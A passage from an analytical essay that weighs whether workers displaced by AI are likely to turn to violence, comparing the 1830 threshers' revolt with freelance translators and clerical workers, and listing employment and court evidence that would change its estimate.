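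The weak hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI strengthens the argument. People who can't get a first job in an occupation receive no redundancy pay, and they may have debts from training for it. They also have fewer family and work commitments to keep them from taking risks.

Caprettini and Voth warn that peace "is not inevitable", because "rapid, regionally concentrated job losses" can quickly lead to violence. The warning is well founded, but by late 2026 the losses from AI were neither as rapid nor as regionally concentrated as those of 1830. The Soufan Center expects the true scale of violent resistance to emerge as displacement accelerates, but this is a forecast, not a finding about displaced workers.

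### The case against it

Freelance translators are the closest match to the threshers and provide the strongest counter-evidence. Their work has been falling for several years and they have had little public support, yet none of them is known to have attacked the companies or machines behind AI translation. Violence could still come later, but its absence so far counts against the idea that losing a task is usually enough to cause it.

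Translators also have little to gain from violence, because an attack would bring back almost none of their work. The clerical workers with the worst prospects are mostly women, and men commit most violent crime. In *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling*, Rinehart (2026) accepts that a dark anti-technology politics is taking shape but rejects the comparison with the Luddites' era.

An isolated attack by a displaced worker is plausible in the next few years, and more likely if displacement speeds up. A wave of targeted resistance like that of 1830 is unlikely while job losses stay gradual, other jobs remain available and attacks cannot restore the lost work. Violence against AI could still increase for reasons other than job loss.

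### Evidence that would change the estimate

A single attack would raise the estimate only if investigators established that the attacker had lost work to AI and had chosen the target for that reason. Several such attacks in different places would raise it much more if the attackers all demanded that a company withdraw a tool. Court records could help if researchers compared defendants' work histories with what they said before the attack.

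Employment data could give an earlier warning if the next displaced workers survey showed that re-employment among office workers had fallen well below the rate for other groups, or that job losses were clustered in particular towns. A survey that followed freelancers and first-time jobseekers for several years would cover people the official figures miss. Researchers could ask them about protest and violence before and after they lost work, using methods that let people admit support for a crime without revealing their individual answers.

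The estimate would fall if AI closed large call centres in places with few other jobs and the former staff voted, protested or moved away without attacking anything. Such a case would be the nearest thing to a fair modern test of 1830, and it would count for more if those workers had little public support and blamed AI for their losses.
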